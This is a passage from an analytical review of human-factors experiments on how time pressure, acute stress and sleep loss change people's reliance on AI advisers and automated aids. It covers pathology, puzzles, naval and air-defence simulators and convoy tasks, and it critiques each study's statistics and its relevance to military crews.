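Haduong and Smith measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They calculated how often participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right answer when the AI was right, and how often participants whose first answer was right kept it when the AI was wrong.

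The effect of the time limit depended on whether the AI's advice came with an explanation. When there was no explanation, participants switched to right answers about as often as they did without the limit, but they resisted wrong advice less often. Both rates fell significantly when ChatGPT supplied a written explanation, and they also fell when the software highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction.

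The two measures don't support the researchers' conclusion that time pressure made the group as a whole rely more on the AI, although two participants said they had relied on it heavily or entirely when timed. The task had only two possible answers, so both measures cover cases in which the participant and the AI disagreed. If people had deferred more, they would have switched to the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong. Instead, under time pressure, the groups that received explanations switched less often when the AI was right and more often when it was wrong. The deadline seems to have made them worse at judging the advice.

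The estimates are also imprecise. Each person saw eight reviews per condition, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. Since people get about 55 percent right without advice, each measure is based on roughly two reviews per person in each condition. In the statistical models, time pressure and explanations were each associated with people keeping their right answers less often when the advice was wrong, but neither had a clear effect on how often people switched to right answers.

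When people risked losing money, they spent 40 percent longer on their first answer than in the ordinary condition and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Under the time limit, they used an average of 20 of the 30 seconds allowed per review. They could have thought for longer, so part of the limit's effect must have come from feeling rushed. The experiment never applied high stakes and a short deadline at once, although the two occur together in combat.

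### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were new to their task, but Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 people who worked with tissue samples professionally, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 images without help and then, two weeks later, saw the same images with an AI's estimate. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

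For half the images in each round, participants had a ten-second timer. After 7.5 seconds, the software blurred the image and the AI's output. Participants could still enter an estimate after the timer ran out.

The researchers measured alignment with the AI's advice by comparing two distances:

alignment = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist first estimated 40 percent, the AI's estimate was 60 percent and the pathologist's final estimate was 50 percent. The final estimate is 10 points from each of the other two, so alignment is 0.5. A score of 0 means the pathologist repeated the first estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's. Average alignment was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.005 in a one-sided test).

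Part of the rise may be unrelated to the AI. The two estimates were made two weeks apart, so a pathologist who ignored the AI would still give a somewhat different answer the second time. The formula counts any change as alignment, even a move away from the advice. If the first estimate is 40, the AI's estimate is 60 and the final estimate is 20, alignment is 20 / (40 + 20), or 0.33. Rushed estimates probably vary more, which could affect the scores in the timed condition.

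The averages also mix right and wrong advice. A narrower analysis covered only cases in which the pathologist and the AI had erred in the same direction and the final estimate was also wrong. For each percentage point between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the timer and 0.56 points further with it. Hurried pathologists thus stayed closer to mistaken advice even when it differed from their first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues had instead expected hurry to make people favour advice that matched their own opinion. But because they selected cases partly by whether the final answer was wrong, this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of right and wrong advice.

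*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, also found significantly more reliance on AI under time pressure. Wrong advice appeared to do more harm under time pressure than the time pressure alone would explain. But the overall loss of accuracy from time pressure was less evident with the AI's help than without it. The same aid can therefore improve a hurried expert's average accuracy while reducing it in cases where the advice is wrong.

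### Did a 30-second limit triple the odds of following a faulty AI?

In a *Stanford Daily* opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) cited an experiment from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Gupta wrote that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The paper's abstract gives a different impression because it makes a different comparison. It says that time pressure shifted baseline performance, but that people still generally did well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong.

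Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. Participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each about half the time, with a short and confident explanation.

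The second of their three experiments included time pressure and had 485 participants, some in a laboratory and most online. Of these, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone also got one puzzle without the assistant. The researchers marked an answer as wrong if time ran out.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its advice when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
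| Followed its advice when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when there was no assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |

These figures show no increase in reliance. Under the time limit, people consulted the assistant a little less, followed wrong advice about as often and followed right advice less often. The changes for wrong and right advice did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.102), so the experiment doesn't establish that time pressure made people less selective about which advice they followed.

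The tripled odds come from a later analysis that pooled all three experiments, with 1,372 participants. It covers only the puzzles on which a participant consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer from it. Participants either followed the wrong answer, rejected it and solved the puzzle, or rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave reported the shares for the last two outcomes under time pressure and roughly how much time pressure had changed them. The other shares can be calculated by subtraction.

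| When the assistant was wrong | No time pressure | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it but still answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

The odds here are the number of people who followed the wrong answer for each person who successfully corrected it. Without time pressure, they are about 76 to 18, or 4.2. With it, they are 80 to 6.2, or 12.9, about three times as high. Shaw and Nave's statistical model gives an odds ratio of 3.19, so it appears to make the same comparison. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large.

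The odds tripled mainly because successful corrections became rare. The share of people who followed the wrong answer rose by only about 4 percentage points. If all rejections count as overrides, including the unsuccessful ones, the odds rise by roughly a quarter, from about 3.2 to 4. In the second experiment alone, the odds fall slightly. The pooled figure of 80 percent differs from the 72.3 percent reported earlier for the same timed participants. The two analyses must have counted some answers differently, perhaps those for which time ran out.

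The abstract's statement is based on accuracy instead. In the pooled data, the time limit cut the share of correct answers by 13.5 percentage points when people had no assistant, by 13.5 when the assistant was right and by 11.3 when it was wrong. Because these drops were similar, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice stayed almost as wide. The odds of a correct answer were 15.5 times higher with right advice than with wrong advice without time pressure or incentives, and 14.3 times higher under the time limit.

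Both statements are therefore accurate, but a reader of the opinion piece could easily conclude that hurried people were three times as likely to follow a faulty AI. That would be impossible, since about three-quarters of those who consulted it followed it anyway, and tripling that share would exceed 100%. The better-supported finding is that hurried people who rejected bad advice often could not find the right answer themselves. This would matter more to an officer choosing among several possible targets than to a crew deciding only whether to fire, because a crew that rejects a wrong "hostile" label and holds fire has already made the correct decision.

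A correct assistant made people under a time limit much more accurate than they were alone, but it did not clearly reduce the accuracy they lost because of the limit. In the pooled results, that loss was equal with right advice and with no assistant. Shaw and Nave argue that a correct assistant can protect people from the effects of hurry, because the loss was smaller among those who used it more. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with right advice fell from 80.0 percent without the limit to 71.3 percent with it. Among those who used it once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5 to 34.0 percent. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The pooled results don't depend on that choice.

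Trust was more consistently linked to use of the assistant than the time limit was. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the assistant and to follow it, and the time limit did not significantly change either relationship. Haduong and Smith, by contrast, found that participants who said they trusted the AI adviser more were less likely to switch to its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have come to trust the adviser more because it had confirmed their first answers. Ten participants said they began to rely on it for that reason.

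### Why the results differ

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | Time limit | How often it was right | Effect on following right advice | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | With the case | 60 seconds, suggested | 60% best, 20% second-best | Not reported | Rose from 41% to 59%, including second-best advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues | After a first answer | 60 seconds, then 20, suggested | 60% best, 20% second-best | Not reported | Rose from 36% to 44%, including second-best advice |
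| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | 50% | Little change, or fell if the AI gave an explanation | Rose |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image | 10 seconds, then blurred | Very accurate on about half | Not reported separately | Appeared to rise |
| Shaw and Nave | On request | 30 seconds | About 50% | Fell from 80% to 67% | Little change |

Whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgement explains part of the pattern. Time pressure increased reliance most clearly when the advice was on the screen from the start, as it was for Swaroop and colleagues' first group and for the pathologists. The pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, but few could have remembered them for 20 images. When people had just given their own answer, the effect was smaller or mixed, and in Cao, Gomez and Huang's work time pressure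 often reduced reliance.

Shaw and Nave's participants got advice only if they asked for it, and they had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, consult the assistant, read its reply and type an answer. This may be why time pressure did not make them use the assistant more. An operator needs no effort to obtain a label that appears automatically on a radar screen, so these results are a poor guide to how a missile crew would respond to one. They are more relevant to an intelligence officer who has to type a question into a chatbot.

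A deadline can stop people from checking a machine's advice only if they had a way to check it. The alien puzzles had all the necessary rules on the screen, so participants with enough time could test the advice. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone who thinks to add up the two prices can easily check the answer. In both experiments, people with more time were better at avoiding or correcting the machine's mistakes. Participants judging hotel reviews had no such test, so many looked for typing errors or vague descriptions, and several admitted to guessing. Extra time gave them little more information. The pathologists could have counted the cells, but not in ten seconds, and they wouldn't normally do so at work either.

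Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, found that giving people more time made them rely less on the AI's suggestion and more on their own knowledge. Extra time helps only if they have relevant knowledge. For an air defence crew, the benefit would depend on whether a second sensor or another unit could supply evidence in time.

The aid's reliability should also matter, at least if people can judge it. The alien adviser scored 0.70, compared with 0.51 for hurried people working alone, so following it more often was a good response. The hotel adviser was right half the time, slightly less often than people usually were, so deferring to it more would not have helped. Shaw and Nave's assistant was also right only about half the time, but hurried participants solved just 32.6 percent of the puzzles alone, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

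But none of these experiments varied the adviser's overall reliability along with the time limit. Comparing them means comparing different tasks and different people, so what looks like an effect of reliability could have another cause. Participants also had little chance to learn how reliable the adviser was, because they received no feedback during the main task. An experienced crew would have some idea of how reliable its software had been, though perhaps not in the conditions of a particular battle.

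### Limits of these experiments

Nobody in these experiments was in danger or able to harm anyone else. The participants were mostly civilians working at home for a few dollars, on tasks they had learned minutes earlier. The pathologists are closer to a trained crew, but there were only 28 of them. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that deadlines in a pathology laboratory come from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown for each sample.

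The time limits ranged from ten seconds to about a minute, which is close to what an air defence crew might have for one track, but most could be exceeded with little or no penalty. The alien doctors and the pathologists could carry on after time ran out, and a slow reader of hotel reviews lost only a 50-cent bonus. A missile crew that takes too long may lose the chance to decide. Missing a real deadline could also change how people use the machine. For instance, they might learn to accept its label early in case they run out of time. These experiments were too short, and their penalties too mild, to show whether that happens.

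The experiments also measured reliance much better than trust. None established whether a time limit changed how much people trusted the adviser. When hurried participants followed its advice more often, they may have trusted it more, doubted themselves more, or just had less time to look for a reason to disagree.

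## Laboratory experiments on acute stress, emotion and fatigue

The deadline experiments put people under time pressure but gave them nothing to fear. Soldiers can also be stressed when they have plenty of time, for example while waiting for an attack. To study stress and fatigue separately from time pressure, experimenters have embarrassed people, threatened them with electric shocks or kept them awake all night, and then observed how they made decisions.

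### Producing stress and checking that it worked

In the Trier Social Stress Test, a volunteer gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of judges. The test takes 15 minutes, and a comparison group does a milder version on the same timetable. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) chose this test for *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* because laboratory methods raise cortisol most when people feel judged and can't control what happens.

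Another way to cause stress is to threaten people with electric shocks. Much of the stress comes from waiting for the shock, so experimenters can sustain it throughout a task. Some combine the threat with virtual reality, which lets a soldier hold a rifle and face a figure walking towards him.

Researchers then have to check that people were stressed, using anxiety questionnaires and bodily measures such as heart rate and cortisol. The timing of a cortisol sample matters because the hormone typically peaks 30 to 60 minutes after the stressful event, according to Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*.

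A pilot study at a US Navy laboratory shows how hard it is to run such experiments well. Murray, Yanagi and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Cognitive Performance*, tested 67 men aged 18 to 30. One group did timed mental arithmetic on software that made the problems harder to keep the men struggling. A second group played an infantry soldier on a street in an Iraqi city, using a Marine Corps training simulator. A control group sat and read. The stressful tasks lasted 12 minutes in all, and the experimenters told about half of the men who did them that they were performing surprisingly badly. Everyone then took nine computer tests of abilities such as memory, reasoning and reaction speed.

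The stressed men did no worse on the tests than the men who had been reading. They reported feeling stressed, but the physical evidence of stress was much less clear. Cortisol fell throughout the session in both groups, and heart rate hardly differed between them. Scores on the two stress questionnaires correlated closely with each other (0.81), but the men's stress ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with their cortisol. Two other physical measures did differ between the groups, but the analysis seems to have treated repeated readings from the same man as if they came from different men, which makes weak effects look more certain than they are.

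Murray and colleagues suggested several reasons why the tests showed no effect. The tests took so long that the stress wore off while the men were doing them. The study compared different men, rather than the same men with and without stress, which made small effects hard to detect. The stress may also have been too mild. The ethics board had discussed at length how far the researchers could go, and the tasks they used were a compromise.

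Stress is easier to detect in the field than in the laboratory. *An Examination of Subjective and Objective Measures of Stress in Tactical Populations* reviewed studies of soldiers, firefighters and people in similar jobs, in settings that included survival school, mock captivity and real fires. Cortisol rose in all sixteen studies that measured it. Laboratory experiments that show no effect of stress may do so because their participants were not very stressed.

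### Stress with a reliable and an unreliable partner

McGuire and Bernkopf succeeded in stressing their participants, 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, of whom 75 were on active duty and 63 were men. After the Trier test, cortisol was around 70 percent higher in the stressed group than in the comparison group, and anxiety scores had risen by almost 10 points.

Participants then completed 100 trials in which they had to work out which of three numbers came next in a sequence. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw an AI partner's answer and made a final choice. They switched between two AI partners every ten trials. One partner was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but the researchers had told everyone that both were right about 90 percent of the time. Everyone earned 40 cents per correct answer. Half knew this and could see their earnings on the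 screen. McGuire and Bernkopf call this group "motivated". The rest learned about the money only afterwards.

McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance by the switching rate and expected stress to raise it. In the full sample, neither stress nor motivation had a significant effect. The only clear result was that people switched more often for the more accurate partner. This effect was large, with partner accuracy accounting for 58 percent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.58).

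The effects of stress and motivation that the paper's abstract reports come from an analysis of the men alone. They appeared only with the reliable partner:

- Among the 31 men who did not know about the money, those under high stress relied on the reliable partner less than those under low stress (d = 0.81, p = 0.034). Here d is the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 is usually considered large.
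- Among the 29 men under high stress, those who knew about the money relied on it much more than those who did not (d = 1.47, p < 0.001).
- Among men who knew about the money, stress made no difference.

Motivation therefore seems to have mattered more than stress, and it may have protected the men from stress's effect. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that unmotivated men under stress failed to notice how good the reliable partner was. But the researchers analyzed the men separately because the men's results differed from those of the whole sample, and such findings often fail to replicate. The study had too few women to compare the sexes. The three-way effect that justifies splitting the men up this way was only just significant (p = 0.043).

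McGuire and Bernkopf also describe the men's reliance on the weaker partner, between 51 and 60 percent, as matching its true reliability, but such a match is a doubtful standard for good calibration. Suppose a participant working alone is right half the time, the participant's and the partner's errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong numbers. The two would then disagree on about 56 percent of trials, as they did in the experiment. When they disagreed, the 60 percent partner would be right half the time and the participant only a third of the time. With the 90 percent partner, the figures would be 86 and 10 percent. On these assumptions, people would have earned most by switching to the partner's answer every time, even with the weaker partner, so the stressed men who relied less on the better partner were reducing their earnings.

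Participants took longer to reject a partner's advice than to accept it. The gap was clearest for motivated participants working with the reliable partner (d = 0.81) and for motivated participants under high stress (d = 0.70). McGuire and Bernkopf take the slower rejections as a sign of more deliberate thought. That would be evidence against the theory that stress pushes people towards intuition, at least when they are motivated. But final choices took little more than a second on average, which leaves little time for deliberation, and people may hesitate before contradicting a partner that is usually right.

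In the full sample, stressed participants reported more trust in both partners (p = 0.009) but were no more likely to take their advice. The researchers had predicted no change. They also measured trust without a questionnaire, by letting participants invest money with each partner. The amounts invested were almost unrelated to how often participants had followed the partner's advice (a correlation of 0.10).

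### Stated trust after an imagined emergency

Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, found the opposite effect on stated trust. They asked 36 people in Beijing to read a short text about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The severity of the emergency in the text differed across three groups of 12. Participants then made 15 choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy. After each choice, an AI adviser recommended an option, and they could switch to it or keep their own.

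On a seven-point scale, average trust in the adviser was 3.7 in the high-stress group and 4.7 in the low-stress group (p = 0.030). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted advice that conflicted with their own choice. When participants were buying supplies for a group of people, the high-stress group accepted 55 percent of such advice and the low-stress group 30 percent. With 12 people in each group and wide variation among them, this gap could easily be due to chance. The gap is still worth testing again because six people in the high-stress group said in interviews that they had relied on the adviser when choosing for others. One reported feeling unsure and assuming that an algorithm must know better. Officers also choose on behalf of others, and this person's account fits the earlier argument that self-doubt can raise reliance without raising trust.

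The researchers also measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which rises when that area is more active. They used 19 sensor channels:

| Channels with a significant rise | High stress | Low stress |
|---|---|---|
| While imagining the emergency | 10 | 5 |
| Deciding alone | 9 | 3 |
| Deciding with the adviser | 4 | 7 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop in the high-stress group may reflect lower trust in the adviser. It could equally mean that stressed people left more of the thinking to the adviser, which would be closer to reliance. Counting the channels that pass a significance test is also a poor way to compare groups, since a channel can pass in one group and narrowly fail in the other.

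In both experiments, stress changed how much people said they trusted the machine but did not clearly change how the group as a whole used it. Stated trust rose in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment and fell in the other. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Satterfield and colleagues and by Litaker and Mayhorn, in which stress reduced trust in intelligent systems or reliance on them, so McGuire and Bernkopf's result is the unusual one. The kind of task may explain some of the difference. The naval participants rated their partners after 100 trials in which the advice was either right or wrong. The quarantine choices had no correct answers, so participants had little to judge the adviser by except how it made them feel.

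In 2011, Merritt asked whether mood affects trust in automation. In the Beijing experiment, the bad feeling came from an imagined epidemic unrelated to the adviser. In combat, soldiers could associate their fear with the machine much more strongly, especially if the machine has just been wrong.

The quarantine experiment can't show whether stress made people's reliance better or worse, because the advice was neither right nor wrong. Its method of producing stress was also weak, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The medium- and low-stress groups barely differed.

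### Friend or foe under threat of shock

Cantelon and colleagues tested 79 American soldiers on a task much closer to combat. All were men, with an average age of 23, and most had never deployed. Each stood in a virtual-reality room with a rifle while animated soldiers walked towards him. He had to shoot those in enemy camouflage and let those in friendly camouflage pass. Some uniforms blended the two patterns, for example 65 percent enemy and 35 percent friendly.

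Every soldier did this on two days. On one day, a belt around his torso gave him an electric shock after each mistake, and on the other it only vibrated. Beforehand, he had raised the strength of the shock until he no longer wanted to go further, and the experimenters used the level below that.

The shocks did not frighten the soldiers much. Anxiety and cortisol were about the same on the days with and without shocks, although heart rate during the shooting task averaged 90 beats per minute with them and 83 without. This was partly because the sessions took place in the morning, when cortisol falls naturally. The soldiers could also partly predict the shocks, because they knew when they had probably made a mistake. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reported that electric shocks did change cortisol in a task where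 people had to learn which pictures predicted a shock. Participants felt more stressed the more uncertain the shocks were.

With the shocks, the soldiers fired slightly earlier, while the target was further away, and felt less sure of their decisions (3.3 on a five-point scale, against 3.8). They were no worse at telling friend from enemy. Blurring the uniforms had a much greater effect:

| | Enemies shot | Friends shot | Lean (c) |
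|---|---|---|---|
| Clear uniforms, vibration | 64% | 11% | +0.43 |
| Blurred uniforms, vibration | 81% | 29% | −0.16 |
| Clear uniforms, shocks | 82% | 12% | +0.13 |
| Blurred uniforms, shocks | 77% | 27% | −0.06 |

The last column shows which way the soldiers leaned when in doubt. The formula is

c = −0.5 × (z(enemies shot) + z(friends shot))

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. A negative c means a lean towards shooting. For blurred uniforms without shocks, z is 0.88 for enemies and −0.55 for friends, so c is −0.5 × 0.33, or −0.16. The values here come from the group averages, whereas Cantelon and colleagues calculated c for each soldier, but the direction is the same. When they could not tell who was coming, the soldiers became readier to shoot, and they shot more than twice as many friends. They did so whether or not a mistake would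 hurt.

The figures for individual conditions are rough, because each soldier judged only 15 targets a day. On the day without shocks, for example, soldiers shot fewer enemies in clear uniforms than in blurred ones, which is odd. Earlier studies that Cantelon and colleagues cite did find that threat of shock made people shoot more friends. Participants in one of them said they had fired at everybody because it seemed the best way to avoid being "shot" themselves.

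No machine gave the soldiers advice, so the experiment bears only indirectly on trust in machines. The threat of shock lowered the soldiers' confidence but not their accuracy. If Gao and Lee's model is right about self-confidence, a frightened soldier might therefore hand a decision to software that is no better at it than he is, which an experiment could test. Because he decides sooner, the software's label would also have to reach him sooner to affect his decision.

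### A night without sleep

An experiment in Berlin contradicted Hockey's theory of compensatory control, which suggests that tired people will protect their main task and drop extra work such as checking a machine's advice. Researchers trained 32 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin, in which valves leaked and gas levels drifted. A software aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it.

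Each student worked one daytime session and one from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half of the students did the night session second. The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Seconds before ordering a repair | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| Followed the one wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

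The sleepy students seem to have known that they were impaired and taken more care. But they rated the work as more effortful and responded more slowly to a side task. Half of the students had a version of the aid that also carried out the repair once they approved it. When the aid was switched off and they had to manage the faults themselves, these students had more trouble at night than by day.

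The difference between seven students and one is large, but each person received only one wrong diagnosis. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04. The seven students who followed the bad advice by day were well rested and could have caught the error from the available readings, so this is automation bias in the strict sense. On average they opened only about 62 percent of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it opened all of them.

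Clegg, Wickens and colleagues repeated part of this with the same simulation in a NASA-funded experiment, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They compared 49 people working at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. The morning group again monitored the system more closely before the aid's first wrong diagnosis (d = 0.67). Unlike the afternoon group, they also took more steps to diagnose that fault than an earlier one that the aid had diagnosed correctly.

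The extra care did not help them get the answer right. When the aid was correct, 89 percent of repair orders were correct, compared with 17 percent when it first gave a wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. Training may explain why the Berlin students did so much better, since a tired operator who checks more carefully still needs to be able to recognize a wrong diagnosis. The Berlin students trained for four hours and then had to pass a test on another day, while Clegg and colleagues' participants learned the simulation in 30 to 40 minutes.

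Fatigue also impaired simple watching more than complicated work. In a second task, Clegg and colleagues had people steer a moving target while watching for several signals. When the steering was difficult, participants noticed a red warning light 85 percent of the time in the afternoon but only 64 percent at 5 in the morning. Watching for the light was the dullest part of the task and the one participants considered least important. Supervising an automatic weapon through an uneventful night is more like watching for that light than diagnosing a fault, so crews may not check as carefully as participants did in the Berlin experiment.

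The results also come from people who had missed at most one night of sleep. *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* reports on an experiment at Washington State University that kept 13 volunteers awake for 62 hours and compared them with 13 others. None of them received advice from a machine. In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Ferguson describes the problem the researchers studied as difficulty adapting to the unexpected. An operator faces this problem when software suddenly becomes less reliable. After two or three days awake, an operator might keep following the software, or keep ignoring it after a repair, even while checking as diligently as the Berlin students did.

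### Fear of death, grief and days without rest

Volunteers in these experiments knew that they would go home unharmed and that they could stop at any time, as one man in the Navy study did. Since lack of control is a large part of what makes the Trier test stressful, the right to leave must make any laboratory stress milder than that of a soldier who can't abandon his position. Asking people to choose their own level of shock has the same drawback, because it also gives them control.

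Experimenters can evoke something a little closer to mortal fear by staging an emergency. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues studied whether people would follow a faulty robot out of a smoke-filled building. People in such an experiment may briefly believe they are in danger, but it is hard to tell how much they trust the robot. Someone who follows it might trust it, might not know a better way out, or might assume that a university would not put visitors in real danger.

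None of the experiments here involved participants who had just lost a friend, or who blamed a machine or an enemy for the death. No ethics board would allow an experimenter to make people grieve. Anger and grief may also last for weeks, and an experiment in which people read a text about an epidemic for three minutes provides very little evidence about either.

The experiments also leave out combinations of pressures. When Murray and colleagues planned their work, they could find no study that established whether stress and fatigue act separately or make each other worse. Their pilot was meant to lead to one. Clegg and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which lost sleep harmed performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day. None of these experiments tested conditions close to those of a crew under attack at 4 in the morning, several days after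 its last full night's sleep.

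## Experiments with military tasks and military participants

Some experimenters have made the task more like combat by having volunteers direct fighters or choose a route for a convoy. Others have recruited soldiers instead of students. None of the experiments below put anyone in danger, so they are better evidence about workload, short time limits and military background than about fear.

### Fighters, workload and a suspect adviser

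In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a thesis supervised by David Biros at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) tested whether busy people use an aid they have reason to doubt. The 40 participants were officers studying at the institute, from second lieutenant to major, and cadets from a nearby university. They worked on a simulator for weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft.

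The software recommended where to send each aircraft. Participants could accept one recommendation with a click or all current ones at once from a menu. They could also direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

Half of the participants read a briefing that said an enemy attack had temporarily disabled the computer system and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. The rest read a briefing without this warning. Within each half, ten people had a light workload and ten had about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy aircraft to deal with. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the software on a scale from 1 to 6.

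| Briefing and workload | Average trust | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, few aircraft | 4.7 | 82% |
| No warning, many aircraft | 4.9 | 84% |
| Warning, few aircraft | 3.5 | 42% |
| Warning, many aircraft | 3.4 | 62% |

The warning lowered trust by more than a point, while workload hardly changed it. But among people who had read the warning, those directing many aircraft accepted 20 percentage points more of the software's recommendations than those directing fewer, even though they didn't trust it more. This fits Hockey's theory that people with a heavy workload keep up their performance on the main task by saving effort elsewhere, since they didn't have time to direct every aircraft by hand.

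Daly concluded that workload changes the relationship between trust and use. That requires workload to have a larger effect on people who doubt the software than on people who don't. The two effects differ by 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, calculated from the published figures. This gives a p-value of about 0.055, so the conclusion is plausible but uncertain. In addition, people who had read no warning were already accepting more than 80 percent of recommendations, so their acceptance rate had less room to rise.

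The menu may also have contributed, because one menu choice accepts more recommendations when more aircraft are on the screen. Participants with many aircraft could therefore have a higher acceptance rate without deciding to rely on the software more often.

The experiment also can't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake. It is unclear whether the suspect software was actually less reliable, because a diagram of the design labels it "85%" reliable but the thesis describes only a change in the briefing. The thesis also counts accepted recommendations without scoring them as good or bad. The participants had about an hour's training, and if the software still made better decisions than they did when hurried, accepting more of its advice was sensible.

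The software dates from 2002, and participants believed that experienced weapons directors had helped design its rules. Its recommendations may have little in common with those of a current AI system. The result is more useful as evidence of what people do when working by hand becomes too slow.

A more recent naval task had no such pressure. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 128 Americans online to work out which of six ships on a simple radar-like display was hunting or shadowing their own. Participants moved their ship, watched how the others responded, and decided when they had seen enough. In earlier versions of the task, people working alone were right about half the time. An imperfect aid that highlighted the most likely ship made people faster and more accurate, and they often took its advice, but their detection still fell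 short of what was possible. Operators with plenty of time may therefore get less from a good aid than they could, so a busy operator's greater use of one may not be a mistake.

### Choosing a route for a convoy

In a program called Convoy Leader, the participant must choose the safest of three routes through a hostile city. One route clearly looks best on a map that shows enemy territory and where roadside bombs have exploded. In a video, an intelligence officer recommends a second route based on separate information, and nobody recommends the third.

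In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) gave this task to 126 students, who then rated the risk, their workload, and their trust in the map and the officer. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient 0.20), and students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−0.23). Both relationships were fairly weak. Neither perceived risk nor workload was clearly related to the route the students chose.

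This is nearly the reverse of Daly's result, in which workload changed use but not trust. But the two results are hard to compare, because Pearson and colleagues gave every student the same city instead of varying the task's difficulty, and the ratings came after the choice. A student who distrusted the map may have found the task harder for that reason. The workload questionnaire's items also agreed poorly with one another (an alpha of 0.49, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). And the map did not really automate anything, as Pearson and colleagues acknowledge, since students still had to read the answer off it.

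An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes did vary the risk. Its 40 participants relied more on the automated tool when the risk was higher, according to Pearson and colleagues. Pearson and colleagues suggest that their own results differ partly because their clear findings were about how people felt, while Lyons and Stokes measured what people chose. They also question whether the human adviser in the earlier experiment was consistent from one trial to the next, since inconsistency could have pushed people towards the tool.

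*Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students, apparently the same ones, with 29 members of US special operations forces. The soldiers were more likely than the students to take the route that nobody had recommended (p = 0.011), but they were not significantly less likely to follow the automated tool (p = 0.11) or the officer (p = 0.7).

The soldiers who took the third route rejected a human's advice as well as the machine's, so their choice doesn't show that experienced soldiers resist machines in particular. The comparison also doesn't establish which route was safest, so their independence might have been good judgement or algorithm aversion. Each person made only one choice. The soldiers were 38 years old on average and the students 19, so age could explain some of the difference.

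The soldiers also found the same task less risky than the students did (an average rating of 3.1, against 4.5) and less demanding (32, against 46). Experiments that use students to learn about soldiers could therefore overstate the effects of pressure, because a level that strains a student may hardly affect someone who has planned real convoys. They could also understate those effects if soldiers notice dangers on the map that students miss.

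### West Point cadets and civilians

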